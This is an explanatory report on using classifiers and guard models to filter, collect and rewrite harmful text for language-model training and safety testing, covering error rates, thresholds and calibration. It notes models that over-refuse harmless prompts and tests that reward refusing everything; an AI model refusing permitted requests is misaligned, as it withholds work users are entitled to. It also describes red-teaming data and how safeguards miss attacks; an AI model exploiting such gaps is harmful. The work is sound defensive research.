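# Filtering and rewriting harmful data with language models: methods, errors and the risk of making the data more dangerous

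## Why harmful data is filtered and rewritten

A large language model is a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Some of that text is harmful because it contains abuse, fraud, or instructions for attacking people or computers. Developers and researchers handle such text on purpose, but the collections are far too large for people to read, so they often sort them with a classifier, a program that labels or scores text for harmfulness. A classifier may be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as complex as another large language model given written instructions. In some projects, a language model also rewrites the text that the classifier flags.

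Filtering and rewriting are applied to ordinary documents, such as web pages and articles, and to harmful prompts, which are requests to a language model for help with something that would injure people or break the law.

### Where harmful text enters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages. Developers first collect and clean raw data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers adapt the base model by fine-tuning it on selected examples of good answers, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They alternate this training with tests of the model's behaviour until the results meet their specification. Finally, they build the model into a product,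 often with extra software that screens its inputs and outputs.

The reason for filtering or rewriting harmful text depends on the training stage. Before pretraining, the aim is mostly to keep it out of the data. Common pretraining datasets contain toxic, abusive and even illegal content, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and a model's capabilities depend in part on its training data. For example, training on virology papers may make a model better at assisting with dangerous biology, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but notes that it has high costs, makes errors and is complicated by the fact that a text's harmfulness depends on context.

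According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules that remove a small amount of material, for instance by web address or explicit profanity. The developers of Beam, a recent model, went somewhat further by removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the corpus, but they left detection tailored to individual harms for future work (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

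Developers need harmful prompts for fine-tuning, because an example of a refusal must include a request to refuse. They also need specific examples of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards before they can train against those failures. Beam's developers trained a second copy of the pretrained model on safety data alone, then merged what it had learned with the main model's abilities.

The training data for guard models must also include examples of the harmful content they should catch. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and it typically runs alongside the model that answers the user. One such model, *GLiGuard* (2026), was trained on a single existing collection of labelled prompts, with added labels for the type of harm, and tested on five others.

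Whether a guard model labels the prompt or the answer matters, because a prompt's label describes the request and is a poor guide to how a given model will answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labeled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts led to a harmful answer from any of the seven models.

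Evaluation is the most common reason for publishing safety data. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets on language model safety published between June 2018 and December 2024. They defined safety broadly, including social bias and moral values as well as dangerous requests. Researchers had built 112 of the datasets for evaluation, and only six consisted of model conversations for training. In the simplest test of refusal, an evaluator sends harmful prompts to a model and counts how often it declines.

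### Removing and collecting

All of these uses involve either removing harmful text or collecting it. Both use a filter, which consists of a classifier, a threshold (the score above which a text counts as harmful) and a rule for what happens to flagged text. A filter for removal discards the flagged text and keeps the rest, while a filter for collection does the opposite.

The same scores can serve both purposes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). They kept the safest text unchanged and had a language model rewrite the text with middling scores. They used text that scored 4 or 5, which a conventional filter would have discarded, to create dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

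No classifier sorts text perfectly, and its mistakes have standard names. Suppose that a researcher has 100 prompts, of which 20 are really harmful, and that a classifier flags 24 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 (false positives) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful text that it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The base rate is the share of harmful texts in the data before any filtering, here 20%.

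Moving the threshold generally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the researcher raises it until the classifier flags only 11 prompts, 10 of them harmful, precision rises to 91% but recall falls to 50%. Lowering it would flag more of the harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones.

Precision also depends on the base rate. The classifier in the table catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 prompts were harmful, it would flag 40 of them and five harmless prompts, a precision of 89%. If ten of 1,000 texts were harmful, it would flag eight of them and 99 harmless texts, and precision would fall to about 7%.

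This is a practical problem because researchers often choose the base rate of their own data. The dataset behind *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a system for screening prompts, holds 15,568 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts, so 50.9% are harmful. Its developers balanced it deliberately to avoid misleading accuracy figures, because a classifier that never flagged anything would look highly accurate on a set with very few harmful prompts. Balancing is reasonable for training and comparison, but a precision figure from a balanced set is a poor guide to how the same classifier would perform on a web corpus where harmful text is rare.

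### How the costs change with the job

When a filter is used to remove harmful text, a false negative is usually worse than a false positive, because the harmful text stays in the training data. In the example, four harmful prompts would remain among the 76 that the filter keeps. A false positive removes one harmless document from a collection that may hold hundreds of millions, and a similar document can often replace it. Developers therefore tend to favour recall. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately over-filtered text on hazardous biology to minimise false negatives. Maini and colleagues ran two classifiers and used the higher score for the same reason.

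Filtering too much can also cause harm. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Two annotators judged whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. This figure should not be read as an error rate for the web at large, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the two annotators agreed only moderately.

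The audit used a much larger sample to compare errors across groups. Four of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. Losing wrongly flagged text would matter little if the errors were random, but when they are concentrated on particular groups, filtering can leave those groups underrepresented, and a larger corpus does not correct this.

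Removing harmful text may not be enough to make a model safer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that harmful text in pretraining has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the safety of the resulting system. In one experiment by Maini and colleagues, training on only the safest text raised the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 43.8%.

When the goal is to collect harmful prompts, false positives are the more serious error. Suppose the researcher uses the 24 flagged prompts from the table to test whether models refuse harmful requests. An ideal model would refuse the 16 harmful prompts and answer the eight harmless ones, scoring 67%, while a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The test would therefore rank the less useful model higher, and a developer who fine-tuned a model to refuse the same prompts would also teach it to refuse harmless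 requests.

This second failure is common enough to have its own tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model, cites XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing words that look risky. A model that refuses them is probably reacting to the words rather than to what the user wants.

When a classifier collects harmful prompts for a test, a false negative often means only that one prompt is missing, and the researcher can replace it. But if the classifier keeps missing the same kind of prompt, such as requests in indirect language, the test will have too few of them, and a model may pass without being tested on them.

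Mistakes made in collecting one dataset can also spread to others. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older datasets. A harmless prompt mislabeled as harmful may end up in several tests whose makers never rechecked it.

The right threshold for a classifier therefore depends on its use. The stricter setting described above, with 91% precision and 50% recall, might suit a researcher collecting test prompts, but it would be a poor choice for removal because half of the harmful prompts would stay in the data. A guard model in a live product can tolerate less error of either kind. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that such a model may be too restrictive to use if it blocks too many harmless prompts, and is not an effective safeguard if it misses harmful requests.

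### Rewriting in two directions

A language model can rewrite a text instead of keeping it unchanged or discarding it. Rewriting changes harmful text in one of two directions.

A defusing rewrite turns a harmful text into a harmless one that keeps its topic or wording, in order to save information that deletion would lose. In an example from Maini and colleagues, a language model turned a web page about postcards of lynchings in the United States into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong, so that the history stays in the training data. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the same idea to toxic text in general, and shows that a sufficiently capable general-purpose model can do the rewriting without special training on toxic data.

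Enhancement, by contrast, makes a harmful text clearer, more specific or more plainly harmful. Researchers usually do this to improve a test. A vague prompt invites many different answers, which are hard to grade consistently, and a confused prompt may ask for something that makes no sense. For *CySecBench*, Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) used one model to check cybersecurity prompts for malice and another to rephrase them for clarity, then repeated the check.

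Enhancement can make the data more hazardous. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three terms often used interchangeably: a hazard is a source of potential harm, a harm is the bad outcome, and a risk combines how likely the outcome is with how severe it would be. A text's hazard can be understood as how much the text, or the answer it asks for, would help someone do real harm. A muddled request has little hazard, because even a complete answer to it may be useless.

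The main worry about enhancement is that improving the quality of the data may also make it more useful to someone who wants to do harm. The coherence and detail that make a prompt easier to grade may be just what that person lacked. The usual measures, precision and recall, can stay the same while the hazard rises, because a prompt that is harmful both before and after the rewrite keeps the same label.

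## Defining harm and choosing a classifier

A classifier's precision and recall can be measured only after someone has decided which texts count as harmful. Developers usually record that decision in a policy, a document describing what the classifier should and shouldn't flag. Some classifiers receive the policy along with each text. Others are instead trained on examples that people or other models have labelled under the policy. In both cases, if the policy doesn't settle how to treat some kind of text, people are likely to disagree later about its label.

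### What a policy has to settle

A request is dual-use when the same answer would serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. One example is a request for a script that checks every computer on an office network for a known security flaw. An administrator could use the script to find machines that need updating, but an intruder could use it to find machines to attack.

A policy can define harm by topic or by intent. If it forbids hacking as a topic, the network request counts as harmful, but so do many questions from people who defend networks. *HaloGuard 1.0* criticises topic labels for this reason, since "cyber" covers both abuse and defence, and "self-harm" covers both encouragement and pleas for support. Defining harm by intent avoids that problem, but the network request states no purpose. François and colleagues point out that intent is often hard to discern and may change over time,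 and they suggest also considering the user's ability. A classifier that has only the text cannot check either, so in practice a rule about intent relies on what users say they intend, and a malicious user can lie.

The policy must also specify whether it applies to prompts or to responses. *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta's documentation for its guard model Llama Guard 4, defines all 14 categories of harm in terms of responses, although developers can also run the model on prompts. Applying such a definition to a prompt requires guessing what the response would be. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, defines harm separately for each. A response is harmful if it gives harmful information or advice, but a prompt can count as harmful just for raising a potentially harmful topic. The network request could therefore count as a harmful prompt even if the model replied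 with safe advice about getting permission first.

Developers also have to decide how much help counts as harmful. An explanation of how a security flaw works leaves the reader with much more to do than a working script, which may leave almost nothing. Llama Guard 4's category for non-violent crimes covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" hacking, but it does not define how much help counts as enabling. A sample policy on dangerous activities in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* is more specific. It permits news reports that lack the detail needed to copy the activity, and it defines facilitation as providing instructions, materials or preparation steps. A developer collecting cybersecurity prompts would need to draw a similar line between explanation and working code.

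For dual-use material, it helps to define permitted content as carefully as forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) does this for chemical weapons. Its example rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and restrict help with acquiring or purifying controlled substances or producing them at scale. The paper describes the list of permitted content as essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

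OpenAI's guide also recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy, and four to six short borderline examples, some that violate the policy and some that don't. It advises avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", stating which rule takes priority when two conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. Early testing suggested an ideal length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the model could handle policies of about 10,000. A policy that is too long may confuse the model, so not every borderline case can be resolved by adding another paragraph.

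### How a vague policy becomes classifier error

If the policy does not say whether a network request is harmful, each annotator has to decide alone. The training data may then contain similar requests with opposite labels, and the classifier will learn a compromise that nobody chose. The measured number of errors also depends on who labelled the test set. If they followed a different policy, some of the measured errors will only be differences between the two policies.

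Qwen3Guard shows how large this effect can be. It labels each text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and "controversial" covers text whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The Qwen team tested both modes on public collections of labelled prompts and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. (A classifier with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 73%.) These are the scores of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on four of the seven English test sets:

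| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The columns differ only in how they treat controversial text, which changes the score by up to 15 points, raising it on some sets and lowering it on others. Each mode averages about 86 over all seven sets. The Qwen team's average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each set, which requires already knowing which policy the labels follow. Meta declines to publish comparisons between Llama Guard 4 and its competitors because their models follow other policies.

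Even common terms such as "toxic" have no shared definition. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions of harmful content from earlier work. In one, Google's Jigsaw unit defines toxic content as rude or disrespectful remarks that drive people out of a conversation. Another definition includes hostility conveyed through sarcasm or metaphor, which a reader can recognise only with some knowledge of the world. A polite request for help with a poisoning would not be toxic under Jigsaw's definition, so a toxicity classifier is a poor tool for finding harmful prompts.

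Practitioners also disagree about what counts as harmful. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Two of them found it hard to judge whether a model that supplies a pop song's lyrics has violated copyright. Another struggled to label prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. Answers that comply with a dangerous request but get the facts wrong were also difficult to judge, because they show that the model failed to refuse but may pose little hazard.

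Many of the practitioners adopted existing definitions of harm instead of writing their own policy. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, often with the definitions that came with them, and those who selected prompts with an existing classifier adopted its definition. One exception was a participant who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright. Practitioners who started from scratch also made personal choices. One team collecting prompts about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. None of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

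Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which kinds of disagreement arise, but not of how often they arise at the companies that train the largest models.

### Families of classifier

A keyword list flags any text that contains a listed term. It takes very little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. A list that includes "vulnerability" may flag the network request along with every security bulletin. Without that word, it may miss the request, as well as a much worse one in ordinary words. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used keyword matching as one of three evaluators, and warned that it is easy to get around and produces many false positives and false negatives.

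A bag-of-words model counts the words in a text, ignoring their order, and adds up a weight for each. The weights come from labelled examples, so a word that is common in harmful texts and rare in harmless ones gets a positive weight. Suppose "scan" has a weight of 0.8, "flaw" 0.6, "office" −0.5 and "update" −0.9, and all other words have none. The network request would score 0.9 if it contained the first three words, and 0 if it also contained "update". No single word decides the outcome, and the model is fast enough to process a web corpus on ordinary processors. But it captures almost no grammar. A request that says "I am allowed to test this network" will score almost the same as one that says "I am not allowed to test this network", because they differ by one very common word.

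A small fine-tuned classifier can learn that difference. It typically starts from a pretrained model such as BERT, whose standard version has about 110 million parameters, and it represents each word using the words around it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional classifier collect thousands of labelled examples, and the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe ones have in common. The classifier takes little compute and runs quickly, but gathering the examples takes time, and the classifier must be retrained whenever the policy changes. How it classifies the network request will depend on those examples. If all the scanning scripts in the training data came from criminal forums, it will probably flag an administrator's script as well.

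It is also possible to classify text by comparing the losses of two language models. A model's loss on a text measures how poorly it predicts the text: for each token, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, then average over all the tokens. The developer trains one model on ordinary text and another on harmful text, and computes

score = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the harmful-text model.

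A high score means that the text resembles the harmful collection. Subtracting one loss from the other corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict, whatever its content. If the ordinary model had a loss of 3.1 on the network request and the harmful-text model had a loss of 2.9, the score would be 0.2. An administrator's manual might score the same, because manuals and criminal forums share a technical vocabulary. Because the method measures resemblance, it can also miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar style. It doesn't need a label for each text, but it needs a collection of harmful text to train on and two model runs for every text it scores. The harmful-text model may itself be hazardous.

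A developer can avoid training a classifier by giving a general-purpose language model the policy, the text and an instruction to label it. The developer can then change the policy by editing a document, and the model can explain why it flagged a text. The main drawback is the price of running a large model on every text. Practitioners in the interviews also complained that a model could score the same prompt differently at different times, and one lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its red-teaming work broke the terms of use. Sharma and colleagues tried prompted classifiers first, then moved to fine-tuned ones because they can be cheaper to run and the team could train them against the weaknesses it found.

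### How guard models work

Three recent guard models differ mostly in where the policy comes from and in what they return:

| | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Alibaba's Qwen team | OpenAI |
| Parameters | 12 billion | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | about 20 or 120 billion |
| Policy | 14 built-in categories | 9 built-in categories | written by the user |
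| Output | safe or unsafe, with category codes | safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | the label the policy asks for, with reasoning |

Llama Guard 4 and the main version of Qwen3Guard generate their verdicts as text. For Qwen3Guard, the software inserts the prompt into a template containing the task, the policy, the categories and the required format, and the model completes the template. When classifying an answer, the model also outputs whether the answer is a refusal. Another version of Qwen3Guard gives a verdict after every token, so a product can stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

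Meta adapted Llama Guard 4 from a larger general-purpose model. Meta reused training data from two earlier guard models and added examples with several images, as well as examples in other languages, some written by people and some translated from English. Thirteen of the model's categories follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Meta added one for the abuse of tools that run code. Judging some categories requires knowledge that the text does not supply. Defamation, for example, depends on whether a claim about a living person is false, and Meta recommends more complex systems where such cases matter.

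The Qwen team trained its model on more than 1.19 million samples, including human-labelled and model-generated ones. Ordinary chat models rarely produce unsafe answers, so the team used a base model to generate them. For samples without labels, the team took a vote among several versions of Qwen, and it reports an F1 above 0.9 for these votes against a human-labelled set.

Few samples were labelled controversial, so the team generated more of these labels automatically. It split the data in half and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the half it had not trained on, and the team labelled a text controversial if the two models disagreed about it. The label therefore marks text that two models classified differently, which may not be text that people would disagree about. The report first finds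 that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then contradicts this by describing the strict model as the one with extra safe examples.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, objects that Qwen3Guard's users can choose only between strict and loose, because a verdict in words gives them no score on which to set a threshold. But the model's weights are public, so a developer who runs it can use the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe" as a score. Users of a closed service often can't do this, since, as François and colleagues note, some services do not return probabilities.

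OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool, which was first trained with rewards for matching the judgements of human experts. The user supplies a policy with each text and can choose how much the model reasons before it answers. Supplying a policy suits new or unusual definitions of harm, for which few labelled examples exist. OpenAI concedes that for established definitions, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better and cost less.

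Llama Guard 4 must label the network request safe or unsafe, but its definition of hacking doesn't make clear which label is right. Qwen3Guard can label the request controversial, which leaves the decision to whoever chooses the mode. The label from gpt-oss-safeguard should depend on the policy it receives. The request would violate a rule against scanning without proof of permission, but might not violate a rule against breaking into computers.

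### Turning written rules into training examples

Harmful examples are scarce and slow to label, so developers increasingly generate them. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic specify their training data with a list of permitted and restricted content, which they call a constitution.

The researchers start with a helpful-only model, one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It writes queries across all the categories in the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each. Another language model removes any refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them in the ways attackers do. To reduce false positives, they add a pool of harmless queries collected from contractors rather than real users. Finally, they fine-tune one classifier to screen inputs and another to screen outputs.

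The main advantage is speed. If the researchers find a gap in the policy, they can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for annotators. For the network request, they could permit people to check their own systems, restrict searches for other people's vulnerable systems, and have the model write thousands of examples of each. The classifiers were also practical to use. They raised refusals in Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. Anthropic has since worked on cheaper versions, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) cites one that reuses a model's internal representations instead of running a separate classifier.

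However, how well a rule works depends on the examples that the model writes for it. If the model writes a harmless query under a restricted heading, the classifier learns to flag harmless queries. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which adapts the method for a guard model with public weights, warns that model-written prompts also tend to be clean and uniform, so a classifier can look accurate in testing and then do worse on the messier prompts of real users. Its developers therefore imitate the style of real prompt collections.

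HaloGuard also pairs every harmful subcategory with a harmless counterpart, to stop the classifier from relying on keywords. The counterpart keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the purpose, for instance from an attack to a news report or a defensive exercise. The Qwen team made pairs too, but its example keeps the sentence structure and replaces a weapon with a cake. This teaches the classifier to ignore the verb, but it can still tell the two texts apart by the name of the weapon. A classifier trained only on such pairs could still flag every historian who mentions the weapon. HaloGuard's pairs are harder to write, but they are the kind that would help with the network request.

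### Cascades and panels

The most capable classifiers take too much compute to run on every text. A cascade reduces the compute needed by running a lightweight classifier on all the texts and passing only the suspicious ones to a better one. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out the relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews. O'Brien and colleagues also used a cascade to filter pretraining text for *Deep Ignorance*.

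Suppose that 10,000 of a million texts are harmful. One classifier uses one unit of compute per text and flags 50,000 texts, including 9,800 of the harmful ones. A second classifier uses 1,000 units per text and flags 90% of the harmful texts and 2% of the harmless texts it receives.

| | Expensive classifier alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in units | 1,000 million | 51 million |
| Harmful texts flagged | 9,000 | 8,820 |
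| Harmless texts flagged | 19,800 | 804 |
| Recall | 90% | 88% |
| Precision | 31% | 92% |

Precision improves because the first classifier, which uses less compute, raises the share of harmful texts from 1% to about 20% before the second one runs. The real gain would probably be smaller, since harmless texts that the first classifier wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average for the second one too.

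The cascade cannot recover a harmful text that the first classifier misses, so developers should set that classifier's threshold for high recall and accept many false positives. The literature search by Zhang and colleagues had the same structure, with people as the second stage. GPT-4-turbo read 3,087 titles and abstracts and excluded 2,336, then four researchers read the remaining 751 studies in full and kept 372. The researchers gave the model a lenient criterion, which was sensible because the full-text review could correct wrong inclusions but not wrong exclusions.

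A panel runs several classifiers on the same text and combines their verdicts. If three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of texts and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%, but if they all make the same errors, the vote is still wrong on 10%. This is a reason to choose models from several developers, whose training data and policies are more likely to differ. Versions of Qwen cast all the votes that labelled Qwen3Guard's training data, so they may have made the same errors. Models from different developers are not fully independent, because many of them are trained on the same public datasets.

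When several classifiers are combined, the voting rule matters as much as the choice of models. Flagging a text if any classifier marks it as harmful raises recall, which suits removal, while requiring all of them to agree raises precision, which suits collecting test prompts. One interview participant used a method close to the stricter rule. He found candidate prompts with OpenAI's moderation classifier, then kept only those whose answers Meta's Llama Guard classified as harmful. This applied two companies' definitions of harm, but it also excluded any harmful prompt that the answering model had refused.

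Classifiers can disagree because one has made a mistake or because they follow different policies. If Llama Guard 4 passes the network request and gpt-oss-safeguard flags it, adding more models will not show which is right. Someone has to decide what the policy should say about scanning scripts.

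## Measuring false positives and false negatives

Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 1,000,000 prompts, 1% of which are harmful. Its recall is 95%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

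Precision is 9,500 out of 29,300, or 32%, so about two in three flagged prompts are harmless. This happens even with a false positive rate of only 2%, because there are 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

The developer then passes the flagged prompts to a better classifier, which keeps 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 9,025 harmful prompts and 1,980 harmless ones. Precision rises to 82%, while recall falls to 90%.

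Now suppose the developer runs the first classifier alone on 10,000 prompts from a red-teaming project, 80% of which are harmful. It flags 7,600 of the 8,000 harmful prompts and 40 of the 2,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 99.5%. The precision differs from the earlier example only because the base rate has changed.

One formula covers all of these results:

odds that a flagged text is harmful = odds before filtering × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

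For the first classifier, recall divided by the false positive rate is 47.5. In the large collection, the odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 99 before filtering, so among flagged items they are 47.5 to 99, which is a precision of 32%. In the red-teaming collection, the odds are 4 to 1 before filtering and 190 to 1 among flagged items. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would improve these odds by only about 5%, while halving the false positive rate would double them.

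### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If a text has probability p of being harmful, leaving it unflagged costs p × (cost of a false negative) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

A developer who is removing harmful text might decide that a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. A researcher collecting test prompts might decide that a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, which gives a threshold of 80%. The usual default of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

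Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 instead. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can also be written as

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Both kinds of error have the same weight in this formula, so maximising F1 ignores any difference in their costs. Compare two thresholds on the million prompts:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
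|---|---|---|
| True positives | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| False negatives | 500 | 6,000 |
| False positives | 19,800 | 2,475 |
| F1 | 48% | 49% |
| Total cost if a false negative costs 10 and a false positive 1 | 24,800 | 62,475 |
| Total cost if a false positive costs 10 and a false negative 1 | 198,500 | 30,750 |

F1 is almost the same in both columns, but the lower threshold is much better under one weighting of false positives and false negatives and much worse under the other. F1 also depends on the base rate. The classifier with an F1 of 48% here would have an F1 of 97% on the red-teaming prompts.

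Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares classifiers by their expected cost per text instead:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × cost ratio × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier fails to flag. Hu used general-purpose models as classifiers and found that OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% and missed 9%. If 5% of all texts are harmful, OLMo misclassifies 12% of them overall and Qwen 18%. Flagging nothing would misclassify only 5%, so neither model would be worth running if false positives and false negatives were equally bad. If each false negative counts as ten errors, Qwen does best, with 0.22 errors per text, compared with 0.36 for OLMo and 0.50 for flagging nothing.

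The harm from each kind of error is often hard to quantify, so some developers limit the rate of one kind. *Gate AI* (2026) chooses the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%, arguing that users start to ignore or bypass a detector that raises more false alarms. This limit may suit a live product, but it would be too loose for the million prompts. A 1% false positive rate would mean wrongly flagging 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless prompts, so even a classifier that caught all 10,000 harmful prompts would have a precision of only about 50%.

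A filter with a good average score can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. One common average is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A biosecurity screen in *BioFirewall* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.988, but its recall is 72% at a false positive rate of 1%. This recall figure is uncertain because the test had only 362 harmless items, about four of which determine where the 1% threshold falls. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends measuring recall at a false positive rate acceptable for the application, since AUROC can overstate performance when harmless texts greatly outnumber harmful ones.

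The developer should then count the errors at the exact threshold in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 published results for classifiers based on text similarity. The original code estimated error rates by interpolating between nearby thresholds. For one classifier, this gave a false positive rate of 50%, but a direct count found 23 false positives among 1,500 harmless texts, or 1.5%.

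A threshold that works on one kind of harmless text may fail on another. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. With the threshold set on harmless prompts that sound alarming, one probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, while the language model itself refused only 4% of them. To check for this problem, *Gate AI* recalculates the threshold for each data source and measures how much the results vary.

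### Calibration

The cost rule assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores are accurate probabilities. For example, about 70% of the texts that it scores as 70% likely to be harmful should be harmful.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applies to guard models. They group the predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's share of the predictions. Suppose one group has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

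All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.13 to 0.37. Hu corrected them by temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a fixed number called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability. Hu used labelled texts to choose the best temperature for each model, and these ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

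Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order and leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so a developer who uses the default threshold of 50% will get the same labels as before. With any other threshold, the labels can change a great deal. At a temperature of 6, a score of 99.9% becomes 76% and a score of 0.1% becomes 24%. A text with the lower score was far below the 9% threshold for removal before the correction and is well above it afterwards.

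Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are harmful. Half of Hu's texts were harmful. If a classifier is calibrated on such a set, a score of 90% means the odds that a text is harmful are 9 to 1. In a collection where only 1% of texts are harmful, the odds for a text with the same score are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A developer can make this correction by hand if the harmful texts in the two collections are similar and the harmless texts are too.

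A classifier can be well calibrated and still inaccurate. OLMo had one of the lowest expected calibration errors in the comparison, but it missed more than half of the harmful texts. Its confidence also predicted its errors poorly. When Hu set aside the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, as if for human review, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17% on all the texts to 8% on the rest, while OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%.

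Guard models can be confident about texts that people disagree about. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested models on prompts and answers from Southeast Asia, including some labelled "sensitive" because annotators reached no clear majority. The three models whose scores they examined often rated the sensitive texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful, instead of giving them the middling scores the researchers expected. A reviewer who checked only middling scores would miss many of these cases. The same study found that F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma (Google's guard model), so the default of 0.5 understated how well they could do.

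### Estimating what the classifier missed

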